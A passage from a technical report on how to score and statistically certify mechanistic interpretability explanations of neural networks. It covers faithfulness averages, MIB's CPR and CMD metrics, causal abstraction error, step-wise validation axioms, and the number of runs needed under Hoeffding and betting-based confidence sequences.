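Geng and colleagues argue that the replaced activations change the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score well because the replacements happen not to disrupt it. To test this, they took 100 cases in which the worse of two circuits scored higher, and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. In 96 of these cases, the better circuit then scored higher. They tried up to 50 sets of activations per case, which made success easier, but each success also had to hold on new prompts.

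Their measure of which circuit is better also uses resampling, so the poor results for zero ablation are partly evidence that the two ablations disagree. They don't establish that resampling is right.

### Averages that hide errors

Suppose an explanation recovers 0% on one prompt and 200% on another. The average is 100%, although the explanation is wrong on both.

There are three common ways to combine the results. The mean of ratios calculates a recovery for each prompt and averages them. The ratio of means averages the numerators and the denominators separately, then divides. Clipping changes each recovery below 0 to 0 and each one above 1 to 1 before averaging. Here is how they treat four pairs of prompts:

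| Case | Clean − corrupted | Patched − corrupted | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means | Clipped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady shortfall | 4 and 4 | 3.6 and 3.6 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Small errors that cancel | 4 and 4 | 3.2 and 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Large errors that cancel | 4 and 4 | 0 and 8 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| One tiny gap | 4 and 0.1 | 3.2 and 1 | 540% | 102% | 90% |

The mean of ratios is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs give similar results, because it divides by the small difference between them. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent. The original evaluation of the indirect-object circuit used the ratio of means, and switching to the mean of ratios gave substantially higher scores.

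The ratio of means is more stable, but it gives more weight to prompts with large gaps and doesn't prevent cancellation. It can also fall below 0 or above 1 when the overall gap is small. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) lists 817 faithfulness scores for circuits on different versions of their tasks. Of these, 125 are outside the range from 0 to 1, with a minimum of −0.85 and a maximum of 2.49.

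Clipping prevents a 200% recovery from making up for a 0% one. It also keeps scores within fixed limits, as Asiaee's statistical methods require. But it counts a 200% recovery as perfect, and it gives the first, second and fourth cases the same 90% even though they are quite different. A clipped score of 0.972 therefore rules out large shortfalls on many prompts, but not large overshoots.

A more direct measure is the average size of the error, |patched − clean|, divided by the average size of the gap, |clean − corrupted|. This gives 10% for the steady shortfall, 20% for the small errors that cancel and 100% for the large ones. A paper could reasonably report this measure alongside the ratio of means, with the spread across prompts.

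### What newer benchmarks use

MIB takes the replacement activations from each input's fixed partner and measures the faithfulness of a circuit as

f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full network − empty circuit)

Each term in MIB's formula is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the network with every part ablated. The older score that Miller and colleagues studied divides the circuit's logit difference by the full network's, without first subtracting the empty circuit's from each. If the logit difference is 4 for the full network, 3.4 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, the older formula gives 85% and MIB's gives 80%.

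MIB also tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and summarizes the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full network does, the excess improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

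Random circuits have a CMD of 0.75 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2-small. Circuits would get the same score if they recovered none of the model's behaviour with up to half of the connections and all of it with every connection, because MIB draws a straight line between those two sizes. A CMD of 0.75 is therefore a more useful reference point than 1, which is the score for recovering nothing at any size.

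Even when the ablation is fixed, the result depends on which one is chosen. Mueller and colleagues used edge attribution patching, a fast method, to find circuits for the same task. The method's CMD was 0.03 when the search used the same kind of replacement as the test, and 0.29 when it used mean activations.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding parts that work against the right answer. Suppose two helpful parts each add 3 to the logit difference and a harmful part subtracts 2, for a total of 4. A circuit with one helpful part and the harmful part has a logit difference of 1, or 25% of the total. Leaving out the harmful part raises this to 75%, which is a better score under both CPR and CMD. If the circuit has both helpful parts, adding the harmful one lowers the percentage from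 150% to 100%, which improves the CMD score but worsens the CPR score.

Both summaries also give a circuit size between 1% and 2% the same weight as one between 50% and 51%. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose a circuit recognition score (CRS), which gives more weight to small circuits and caps faithfulness at 1. They compare a curve that rises early with one that stays at zero until about 1% of the network and then overshoots:

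| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores better on the first two measures, and the early curve scores clearly better on the third. CRS is more useful for someone who wants a small circuit, but its cap hides overshoot. Errors on different prompts can also still cancel, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over prompts before calculating faithfulness and applying the cap.

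### Why recovered output is not understood mechanism

Recovering 90% of a network's behaviour doesn't mean that we understand 90% of its mechanism. For example, restoring the network's entire final layer recovers 100% of the output but explains nothing about how the network computed it.

A part's recovery also isn't its share of the mechanism, because recoveries need not add up to 100%. Suppose a network gives the right answer if either of two parts is in its clean state. Restoring either part recovers 100%, so the two recoveries add up to 200%. If the network needs both parts, restoring either one alone recovers 0%.

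Real networks have this kind of redundancy. GPT-2-small has backup name movers that become active when the main ones stop working. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the main group's activations, the effect on the output was 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they also held later parts of the network at their original values to stop them from compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the main group and 0.60 for the backups. A circuit can be enough to produce a behavior without being necessary for it, so the researchers also report how much performance falls when they remove the circuit.

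Recovery scores also don't test claims about what the parts compute. Asiaee's 13 heads would recover 0.972 whether or not people thought they tracked repeated names, because the experiment only copies their activations. An interchange intervention tests a claim about what a part computes only if an algorithm predicts the result of the swap.

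## Checking intermediate steps and the parts an explanation leaves out

Most swap experiments check only the algorithm's prediction about the output. Asiaee notes that this is usually the only comparison available. Comparing intermediate values as well requires a rule for reading them, which researchers often don't have.

Output scores can miss two kinds of mistake. An explanation can give the wrong value for an intermediate variable and still give the right output, and it can treat a part of the network as irrelevant when that part matters.

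### A wrong step with the right output

Méloux and colleagues give a small example of an explanation with the right output but a wrong intermediate value. The low-level model doubles a number x to get m, then adds 3 to get z. The incorrect explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3. If x is 2, both output 7, but m is 4 in the low-level model and 6 in the explanation.

Swaps don't reveal the mistake. Suppose x is 2 in the base input and 5 in the source input. The low-level model takes m = 10 from the source and outputs 13. The explanation takes m = 15 and also outputs 13. The two outputs agree for every pair, so the IIA is 100%.

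We can find the mistake either by comparing the value of m in the two models or by setting m to the same number in both and comparing their outputs. Setting m to 6 gives 9 in the low-level model and 7 in the explanation.

Both tests depend on fixing the reading rule in advance, so that a value of 6 means 6 in both models. If the rule could multiply m by 1.5, the explanation would be exactly right. Researchers usually don't know the scale of a trained network's activations beforehand, so they take the reading rule from ordinary runs, and the activation for x = 2 then stands for 6. Rescaling does no harm if we only want to predict the output, but it matters to someone who wants to read m directly or set it to a chosen number.

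*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related case, in which swaps can't distinguish a part that holds a positive number x from one that holds 1/x. Allowing only linear reading rules solves this, because no linear rule turns 1/x into x for more than two values. But it doesn't help distinguish 2x from 3x, which differ only in scale.

### A hidden path that ordinary inputs never use

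The second kind of mistake involves unmapped variables. Suppose a network copies a true-or-false input x to m, and has two other variables, a and b, which are false on every ordinary run. Its output is

y = m OR (a XOR b)

where a XOR b is true if a and b differ. The explanation is that x determines m, m determines y, and a and b are irrelevant. It passes every swap of m, because a and b stay false and y always equals m.

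If we set a to true and leave b false, y is true whatever m is. Setting both to true has no effect, so a test that gives every unmapped variable the same value would miss the hidden path. If we draw a and b at random, they differ half the time, and the output is then wrong whenever m is false. If m is false half the time, a quarter of the tests fail.

The explanation is still accurate for the ordinary inputs. It is misleading for someone who wants to turn off a behavior by setting m to false, because an unusual input or another change to the network could make a and b differ.

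### The causal abstraction error

Méloux and colleagues designed the causal abstraction error (CAE) to detect both kinds of mistake. Like other abstraction errors, it compares the results of the two routes after a single intervention, for example by squaring the difference. The researcher chooses which high-level variables to compare and can include intermediate ones. In the doubling example, setting m to 6 gives a squared error of (9 − 7)² = 4 on z. Setting x to 2 gives no error on z but an error of (6 − 4)² = 4 on m.

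The top-down version of the CAE samples interventions as follows:

1. Choose how many high-level variables to set, with every number up to a limit equally likely, and then choose which ones.
2. Draw a value for each from its possible values, all equally likely.
3. For each of these values, draw a low-level state that translates to it.
4. With some chosen probability, also overwrite the unmapped variables with noise.
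5. Run both models and calculate the error.

The CAE is the mean error over many such interventions, whereas the related errors of Zennaro and colleagues take the maximum. The noise in step 4 is drawn from a bell curve for continuous variables, is a change of −1, 0 or 1 for whole numbers, and is a fresh random value for true-or-false variables. The explanation treats unmapped variables as irrelevant, so the noise changes nothing in the high-level model, and any effect it has on the compared values adds to the error.

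The bottom-up version samples low-level interventions and translates them into high-level ones. Both versions are zero for the same explanations, but they can give different scores to an incorrect one. For example, one system in the benchmark described below has a gene with activity levels 0, 1 and 2, and the high-level model counts only level 2 as "active". Among interventions that set the gene, top-down sampling makes it active in half, while bottom-up sampling makes it active in a third if the three levels are equally likely. An explanation that is wrong only when the gene is active would then have an error rate of 1/2 in the top-down version and 1/3 in the bottom-up version.

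### Ten systems with agreed explanations

To test an error measure, researchers need explanations they already know to be right or wrong. Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten simulated systems, each with an accepted high-level explanation and a hand-made alignment. They then broke each explanation in one or more ways by changing one of the models, the alignment or the conditions.

| System | Low-level model | High-level model | One way they broke it |
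|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law or a refinement of it | Wrong exponent for temperature |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times as fast in the equations |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 randomly moving particles | Heat equation | No diffusion in the equation |
| Heat in two dimensions | Vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Diffusion ten times too fast |
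| Magnet | Atoms with magnetic spins | Standard model of spins on a rigid grid | Spins affect each other twice as strongly |
| Transformer | Network compiled from a program | The program, which ranks three numbers | Reversed ranking |
| Fly embryo | Gene network in six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbors | Reversed rule |
| Logic circuit | Individual wires | Two-bit adder | OR instead of XOR |
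| Transistor circuit | Voltages | One-bit adder | OR instead of XOR |
| 6502 processor | Transistors or logic gates | Logic gates or instructions | One bit stuck at 0 |

More than thirty measures were tested, and they fall into four groups. Observational measures compare outputs on ordinary runs. Functional measures compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs. Information-theoretic measures compare what information the two models hold, and causal measures compare the effects of interventions.

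Méloux and colleagues converted the error scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and required a measure to give at most 0.10 to a valid abstraction and at least 0.15 to an invalid one. Measures based on causal abstraction were best at separating valid from invalid abstractions and applied to the most systems. Several functional and information-theoretic measures gave high errors even to correct explanations, and some others missed many incorrect ones.

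The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the scores on this benchmark, so the thresholds may not separate good explanations from bad ones as well on other benchmarks. Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and its weights come from a compiler rather than from training. The results are therefore stronger evidence about causal explanations in general than about trained language models.

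The gas example shows that the CAE also measures how wrong an explanation is. At low density, the ideal gas law predicted pressure with an error of 0.023. The error rose steadily as the researchers compressed the gas and the particles interacted more. The van der Waals equation corrects for particle size and attraction, and its error stayed below 0.05 up to higher densities, but both errors were close to 1 above nine times the original density. At low density, the van der Waals equation predicted pressure better than the ideal gas law (0.014 against 0.023) but predicted volume (0.052 against 0.040) and temperature (0.044 against 0.028) worse. Each figure comes from only ten samples, so these small differences may be due to chance.

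### Six controlled failures

Méloux and colleagues also designed six pairs of valid and invalid abstractions to isolate particular mistakes. They ran each measure 100 times on both members of a pair and used a statistical test to check whether its scores differed. The pairs include the doubling example and the XOR path. The other four are:

- **Hidden influence:** an unmapped food supply can change the final number of prey.
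- **Spurious mediator:** the explanation is that x affects y through m, but x really affects both separately.
- **Unreachable states:** m can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but ordinary inputs produce only 0 and 2. The low-level model outputs "true" if m is at least 2, and the explanation does so if m is at least 1, so they disagree only when m is 1.
- **Wrong causal direction:** the explanation is that x affects m and y separately, but x really affects y through m.

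Both the top-down and bottom-up versions of the full CAE detected all six. Without noise on unmapped variables, both missed the hidden influence and the XOR path. In the hidden-influence experiment, removing this noise lowered the error from near one to near zero.

The results for IIA are less clear. Méloux and colleagues write that it detected only the spurious mediator and the unreachable states, but this doesn't fit their description of the experiments. The spurious mediator and the wrong causal direction use the same two models, with the roles of low-level model and explanation reversed. Both models set m = 2x + 1, but one computes y as 3x + 2 and the other as 1.5m + 0.5. If x is 1 in the base and 2 in the source, swapping m gives y = 5 in the first and y = 8 in the second. In either case, one value is the low-level model's output and the other is the explanation's, so a swap that reveals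 one mistake should reveal the other.

IIA should also miss the unreachable states, because the researchers copied the swapped values from ordinary runs, where m is never 1. They may have mixed up the numbers from two experiments.

| Failure | IIA, as reported | IIA, as the design implies | CAE without noise on unmapped variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Missed | Missed | Missed |
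| XOR path | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Wrong intermediate value | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Spurious mediator | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Unreachable states | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong causal direction | Missed | Detected | Detected |

In either case, IIA misses four of the six failures. That share can't be taken as its miss rate in practice, because the researchers chose failures that are hard to see. They made the invalid versions match the valid ones on ordinary runs, so observational measures were bound to do badly too. The unreachable states count as a failure only if the explanation is meant to cover values that no ordinary input produces.

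### When noise on unmapped variables misleads

Testing unmapped variables can make a different mistake harder to detect. In the experiment with unreachable states, the full CAE needed more interventions than the version without noise. Méloux and colleagues explain that the noise sometimes pushed the low-level model into the unreachable region even when the explanation was valid, which raised the valid explanation's error and brought it closer to the invalid one's. Reporting errors both with and without noise would separate these effects.

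Noise can also lead us to reject a correct explanation. In the thirteen-neuron network from the start of this report, the four unmapped neurons carry results from the first hidden layer to the output. Overwriting them with noise would change the output, even though the circuit is an exact abstraction of the network.

Méloux and colleagues avoid this problem by labeling such parts "internal" and leaving them out of the test. But someone who gave a and b this label would never find the XOR path. The two cases differ in that setting the mapped neurons in the first hidden layer also fixes the values of the four neurons after them, while a and b can still vary after we set m.

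Because of this labeling, most of the ten systems have no unmapped variables to test. One appendix lists unmapped variables only for the logic circuit and the fly embryo, but another lists none for the logic circuit. The evidence that the noise helps therefore comes almost entirely from the hidden influence and the XOR path, two failures that no other part of the CAE could have detected.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The CAE scores a given alignment but doesn't help find one. All the high-level models in the benchmark are deterministic, so the experiments don't test explanations that include chance.

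The CAE also can't rule out contrived reading rules. Suppose one layer of a network only stores two digits, and the next layer adds them to a third. A reading rule that adds the two stored digits makes the earlier layer appear to hold their sum, with zero error, although the network hasn't added them yet. Méloux and colleagues reduce the risk by using clusters that don't overlap, testing unmapped variables and setting several variables at once. This example would still pass all of those checks.

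### Checking an explanation one step at a time

Palumbo and colleagues take a different approach. They divide the network and its interpretation into the same number of steps and check each pair of steps. Besides a reading rule, this requires a writing rule, which turns the interpretation's values back into activations. Their definition has four main requirements, which they call axioms:

- **Prefix equivalence:** running the interpretation from the input up to a given step gives the value that the reading rule finds in the network at that point.
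- **Component equivalence:** the same holds for a single step of the interpretation that starts from the value read from the network just before it.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the network's output stays the same if the interpretation does all the work up to a given step and the network does the rest.
- **Component replaceability:** the output stays the same if the interpretation replaces only one step.

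The axioms allow for approximation by requiring each condition to hold, at every step, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. An ε of 0.05, for instance, lets each check fail on up to 5% of inputs. The resulting measure scores each comparison as right or wrong, averages over inputs, and takes the worst step. To account for chance, Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval instead of the observed failure rate.

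They applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x0 or not x2", and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 assignments to check. The model is right on 99.76% of test formulas. In their interpretation, it works in three steps:

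1. It divides the formula into clauses.
2. Each of 34 neurons checks the formula against particular assignments.
3. The model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is on.

Two descriptions of the neurons were compared. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and is on if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses small decision trees, which can also require that some assignments make the formula false.

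| Check | ε with decision trees | ε with simple lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of the 34 neurons are on | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| Keeping the model's output when the predicted values replace the real ones | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |

The simple lists describe the neurons less accurately but predict the output better. Together, they cover all 32 assignments, so this interpretation always gives the logically correct answer. It therefore disagrees with the model only when the model is wrong, which is at most 0.29% of the time. Any other correct method of solving the formulas would agree with the model's output equally often, so this agreement is no evidence that the neurons work as described.

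The first row of the table is a strict test, since a formula counts as a failure if the prediction is wrong for even one neuron. If each failed formula had only one wrong prediction, the prediction for the average neuron would be wrong on about 0.5% of formulas with decision trees and 0.9% with simple lists.

The low ε values in the second row also depend on the writing rule. The reading rule counts a neuron as on if its activation is above 0.5, but the writing rule sets that neuron's activation to 2. Without this amplification, ε rises to 0.249 for the decision trees and 0.135 for the simple lists. The model adds up the neurons' effects, and one moderately active neuron may not be enough for it to answer "satisfiable". "Any neuron is on" therefore describes the last step only approximately.

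The replaceability axioms also test some of what the interpretation leaves out. After the first step, the writing rule keeps only the ten clauses and replaces the activations at all other positions with their averages. This replacement changes the model's answer for about 4% of formulas, so the discarded information has some effect.

### Why checking each step separately is not enough

Small errors in the steps of an interpretation can add up, just as they can along a chain of models. If an interpretation has a hundred steps and each is wrong for at most 1% of inputs, there could still be a wrong step for every input.

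Palumbo and colleagues tested this by replacing each clause in the interpretation's first step with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses, this affected almost 10% of formulas. The component-equivalence scores for the second and third steps didn't change, because each of those checks starts from the network's real values. But when the interpretation ran from the beginning, its ε rose from 0.182 to 0.212 for the neurons and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 for the output. Adding the errors of the three separate steps would give a limit of about 0.28 for the output. The actual error is far lower because the final step needs only one active neuron, so many earlier mistakes don't change the output.

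The results for the equivalence axioms also depend on which internal differences count. The first step has no failures in 80,000 test formulas if "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" are treated as the same clause, but ε is 0.849 if the order within a clause matters. It's reasonable to ignore the order here, because it has no logical meaning and little effect on the rest of the model.

The choice is harder in Palumbo and colleagues' other case study, a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. When they rounded the values after the network's second step to one decimal place, ε was 1. When they instead treated values as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation, they found no failures. This makes the check on the second step much like an output test, and they acknowledge that it leaves the axioms less able to validate internal behavior.

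All four axioms use ordinary inputs, so they would miss the XOR path and the unreachable states. They can also miss mistakes about two redundant parts, because replacing either one leaves the other working. Palumbo and colleagues suggest replacing every possible combination of parts but note that nobody can yet do this efficiently.

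## How many runs a score needs

Nobody can try every possible intervention on a large network, so a reported score is nearly always an estimate of a population mean, the average score over all the inputs and interventions that the stated distributions could produce. A network gives the same output for the same input and intervention, so the uncertainty comes from which cases the researcher draws. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable estimates can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

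### Fixing the number in advance

Suppose a researcher decides to do n runs, where a run means one scored intervention, and each score lies between 0 and 1. If the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the sample mean misses the population mean by more than a margin ε:

Pr(|sample mean − population mean| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep this probability at or below δ, the researcher needs

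n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. A margin of 0.05 then requires 3.69/0.005, or 738 runs, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400. The number of runs doesn't depend on the network's size, though each run takes more compute on a larger network. The formula only works for scores with fixed limits. A raw logit difference has no such limits, so researchers have to clip it or make assumptions about its extreme values.

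Runs that share examples are not independent. Geiger and colleagues ran a million ordered pairs in 2021, but the pairs came from only 1,000 sampled examples. A million independent runs would give a margin of about 0.001. A thousand examples make only 500 pairs that have no example in common, and the version of Hoeffding's bound that allows for reuse guarantees only the margin of 500 independent runs, about 0.06, though the actual error is probably smaller. The task of adding three digits has only a thousand possible inputs, so a million ordered pairs can cover every possible pair, and the score then has no sampling error.

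Survey researchers have the same problem when one person answers several questions. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), which covers surveys in which people choose between invented profiles, notes that treating all the answers as independent generally understates the uncertainty. The usual solution is to treat each person, not each answer, as the independent unit.

### Why stopping at a good moment breaks the guarantee

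The guarantee for 738 runs holds only if the number of runs is chosen beforehand and the result is checked once, at the end. People often check the score repeatedly instead, say every hundred runs, and stop as soon as the whole interval lies above 0.90. If the true score is 0.90, each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak and wrongly conclude that the score is higher, since they keep going after an unlucky one.

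Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often a researcher who keeps testing at the 5% level will find a difference between two equally good treatments. The table shows the results.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With no limit on the number of looks, the chance reaches 100%, a result that *Always Valid Inference* (2015) also cites for online experiments. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* reports that in a simulated survey where no attribute had any effect, checking after every 10 people, up to 2,500, produced false findings in about 35% of trials. Hoeffding intervals are wider than the ones in these examples, so peeking at them causes fewer errors at first, but it still voids the guarantee.

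Pocock proposed a stricter threshold. A researcher who plans ten looks at the data can test at about the 1% level each time and keep the overall chance of a false finding near 5%. This works only if the researcher chooses the number of looks in advance.

### Intervals that hold at every check

A confidence sequence removes that restriction. It gives an interval after every run, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true mean. The researcher can therefore stop after any run, for any reason, and the final interval will still have at least a 95% probability of containing the true mean. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed many of the methods now in use, and Asiaee applies them to interpretability scores.

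The simplest version divides the permitted error probability, δ = 5%, among the checks. The check after run n gets a share of 6δ/(π²n²), which is 3.0% after the first run, 0.8% after the second and less after that. The total never exceeds 5%, however long the experiment lasts. The margin after n runs is the Hoeffding margin with that check's share as the error probability.

This freedom makes the intervals wider. After 738 runs the margin is 0.11 instead of 0.05, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 4,172 runs. More refined sequences need fewer runs. Howard and colleagues give one that stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary fixed-sample interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

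To certify that a score is at least 0.90, the researcher continues until the lower end of the interval reaches 0.90.

### Betting against a score

Hoeffding's formula uses only the number of runs and the range of the scores, so it has to allow for scores as variable as coin flips. The scores of a good explanation vary much less. A right-or-wrong score has a variance of 0.25 when the IIA is 0.50 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe a method that needs fewer runs when the variance is low.

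Suppose a researcher wants to rule out a disagreement rate of 0.10, which is an IIA of 0.90. Imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and bets before each run that the network and the algorithm will agree. Each agreement multiplies the bettor's money by 1.05, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. If the disagreement rate is 0.10, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, a bettor who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the money reaches $20, the researcher can therefore reject a rate of 0.10 with 95% confidence, however many runs it took.

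The full method plays one such game for every possible mean m. After n runs, the money in game m is

K_n(m) = (1 + λ_1(B_1 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(B_n − m))

B_t is the score on run t, which is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. The bet λ_t depends only on earlier results, and Asiaee keeps it between −1/2 and 1/2. The example uses −1/2 throughout. The confidence sequence contains every m for which the money has never reached $20.

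If the network and the algorithm always agree, the bettor's money grows by 5% per run and passes $20 after 62 runs. Certifying an IIA of 0.90 for Asiaee's unpruned network, which always agrees with itself, took 64 runs, compared with 889 using the Hoeffding sequence. Each disagreement cancels the gains from about 12 agreements, so an explanation that often fails takes many more runs to certify.

### What certification costs

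In the digit-recognition experiment, the number of runs needed depended on the score. The table gives the number Asiaee needed to certify an IIA of at least 0.90 when each unit had a 0.1 probability of being swapped.

| Smaller network | Estimated IIA | Runs by betting | Runs by Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning, 256 units | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Soft replacement, 256 units | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
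| Soft replacement, 128 units | 0.956 | 131 | 3,393 |
| Soft replacement, 64 units | 0.929 | 1,813 | More than 10,000 |
| Variance-based pruning, 128 units | 0.917 | 4,725 | More than 10,000 |

The network in the first row needed no more runs than the unpruned one, so its 64 runs probably contained no disagreements. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the score approaches the threshold. For the last row, the Hoeffding sequence would need a margin of 0.017, which takes roughly 44,000 runs.

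These stopping times also depend heavily on which random sample is drawn. Asiaee repeated the test in the last row with five other samples, and the median was 1,217 runs instead of 4,725. A single stopping time is therefore only a rough guide for planning an experiment.

For the 13-head circuit in GPT-2-small, the betting method certified a mean recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 runs and at least 0.95 after 357. The Hoeffding sequence took 1,875 runs to certify 0.90 and did not certify 0.95 within the budget of 2,000. For the 7-head circuit, the betting method took 1,545 runs to certify 0.95, more than four times as many as for the 13-head circuit, although the estimated recovery was only 0.013 lower. The smaller circuit needed so many more runs because its estimated recovery, 0.959, is so close to the threshold, which doesn't mean that it is much worse.

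Asiaee also checked whether the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Each check used 500 repetitions on one fixed explanation. In the most demanding check, the researcher looked at the interval after every 10 runs and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand.

| Promised coverage | Actual coverage by betting, with peeking |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.992 |
| 0.95 | 0.966 |
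| 0.90 | 0.930 |

The lowest figure, 0.930, is for the 90% intervals, so it is above their target, though it would be too low for a 95% interval. The Hoeffding sequence contained the true value in every repetition at all three levels, so it was wider than necessary.

### Hunting for failures

A tester who finds a few failures will want to try more cases like them. This skews the average because failures are then overrepresented, but importance weighting corrects for it.

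For example, suppose 1% of swaps are of a rare kind that always fails, and the rest never fail. With ordinary sampling, a tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the tester instead uses 30% of the runs for the rare kind and samples the other 70% as before, rare swaps make up 30.7% of the runs, and 9 runs are enough.

The raw failure rate would then be 30.7% instead of 1%. To correct it, the tester multiplies each score by the probability of that intervention under the original distribution, divided by its probability under the new one. For the rare swaps this weight is 0.01/0.307 = 0.033, and 0.307 × 0.033 is 0.01, the correct rate. If a fraction α of the runs goes to suspected failures, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α), so a single run can't dominate the average. The tester can keep changing which interventions to focus on as results come in, provided each choice comes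 before the score it affects. But if the tester changes the explanation itself in response to failures, the new explanation needs new runs.

The experimental evidence for hunting for failures is weak so far. Asiaee compared ordinary sampling with two alternatives, one favoring units with large outgoing weights and the other favoring units involved in earlier failures. Establishing that a network with an IIA of about 0.55 was below 0.70 took a median over five trials of 88 runs with ordinary sampling, 201 with the method based on weights and 118 with the one based on past failures. Certifying the network with an IIA of about 0.92 took medians of 1,217, 1,708 and 3,800 runs, in the same order.

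Asiaee concludes that the method based on past failures helps to find failures, because it beat ordinary sampling in three of the five trials of the first task. But ordinary sampling had the lower median in both tasks. The first task was also a poor test of finding failures, because about 45% of ordinary runs already failed. A test with rare failures, like the 1% in the example, would be more informative.

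Hunting slows certification partly because the betting method requires scores between 0 and 1, so it has to divide the weighted scores by the largest possible weight. When α is 0.3, this reduces the bettor's gain per agreement from 5% to 3.5%, so certifying even a perfect explanation takes 88 agreements in a row instead of 62.

### Comparing two explanations, or picking the best of many

To compare two explanations, it's best to test both on the same inputs and interventions and average the differences. Suppose each explanation fails on 10% of swaps, but the two give different results on only 2%. The variance of a single difference is 0.02 if they share swaps and 0.18 if each gets its own sample, so sharing reduces the number of runs needed for the same precision by a factor of about nine.

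Hoeffding intervals can't benefit from this. A difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score, so the interval is twice as wide however similar the two explanations are. Asiaee compared soft replacement with random pruning, using 256 units and a swap probability of 0.5, and estimated that soft replacement disagreed with the original network less often, by 0.033. The margin of error was 0.067 with a Hoeffding interval, too wide to tell which method is better, and 0.016 with a betting interval, narrow enough to show that soft replacement is better under those conditions.

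Searching many sites and reporting the best score also tends to overstate that site's IIA. If 100 sites all have a true IIA of 0.80 and each is tested on its own 738 pairs, the highest score will be about 0.84 on average, by chance alone.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. For 100 candidates and a margin of 0.05, each candidate needs ln(4,000)/0.005, or 1,659 runs instead of 738. The number per candidate grows slowly, reaching only 2,580 for 10,000 candidates, but the total is large. A researcher can save runs by dropping clearly worse candidates early, or by choosing the winner on one set of runs and scoring only that one on a fresh set. A fresh set also suits an alignment found by training, because nobody can count how many alternatives were tried during training.

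When a search reports many sites instead of one, the Bonferroni correction is often stricter than necessary, because it limits the chance of even a single false finding. The search can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* describes a procedure for doing this with e-values, which are measures of evidence such as the bettor's money. The procedure works however strongly the tests depend on one another, so it is useful when a researcher tests all the sites on the same inputs.

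### Rare errors

If an explanation fails on a fraction p of cases, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% after about 3/p runs. An error that affects 1% of cases therefore takes about 300 runs to find with 95% probability, and an error that affects one case in a million takes about three million.

By the same rule, a researcher who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Measuring how common failures are takes many more runs than finding one. Estimating a small failure rate p to within a fifth of its value takes about 96/p runs, or 9,600 when p is 1%.

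Méloux and colleagues tested how the number of interventions needed to find an error grows with sequence length. They compiled versions of their benchmark's number-ranking transformer for nine sequence lengths from 2 to 15. The incorrect explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, in which case it ranked that number highest instead of lowest. This happens with probability 1/ℓ in a random sequence of length ℓ. For each length, they measured how many interventions each abstraction error needed to detect the mistake 95% of the time.

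The number of runs grew linearly with ℓ, close to their prediction of 2.5ℓ. That prediction is exact for a length of 2, but the formula above gives closer to 3ℓ for the longest sequences. They conclude that the number of runs needed depends mainly on how rare the error is, not on the network's depth or width.

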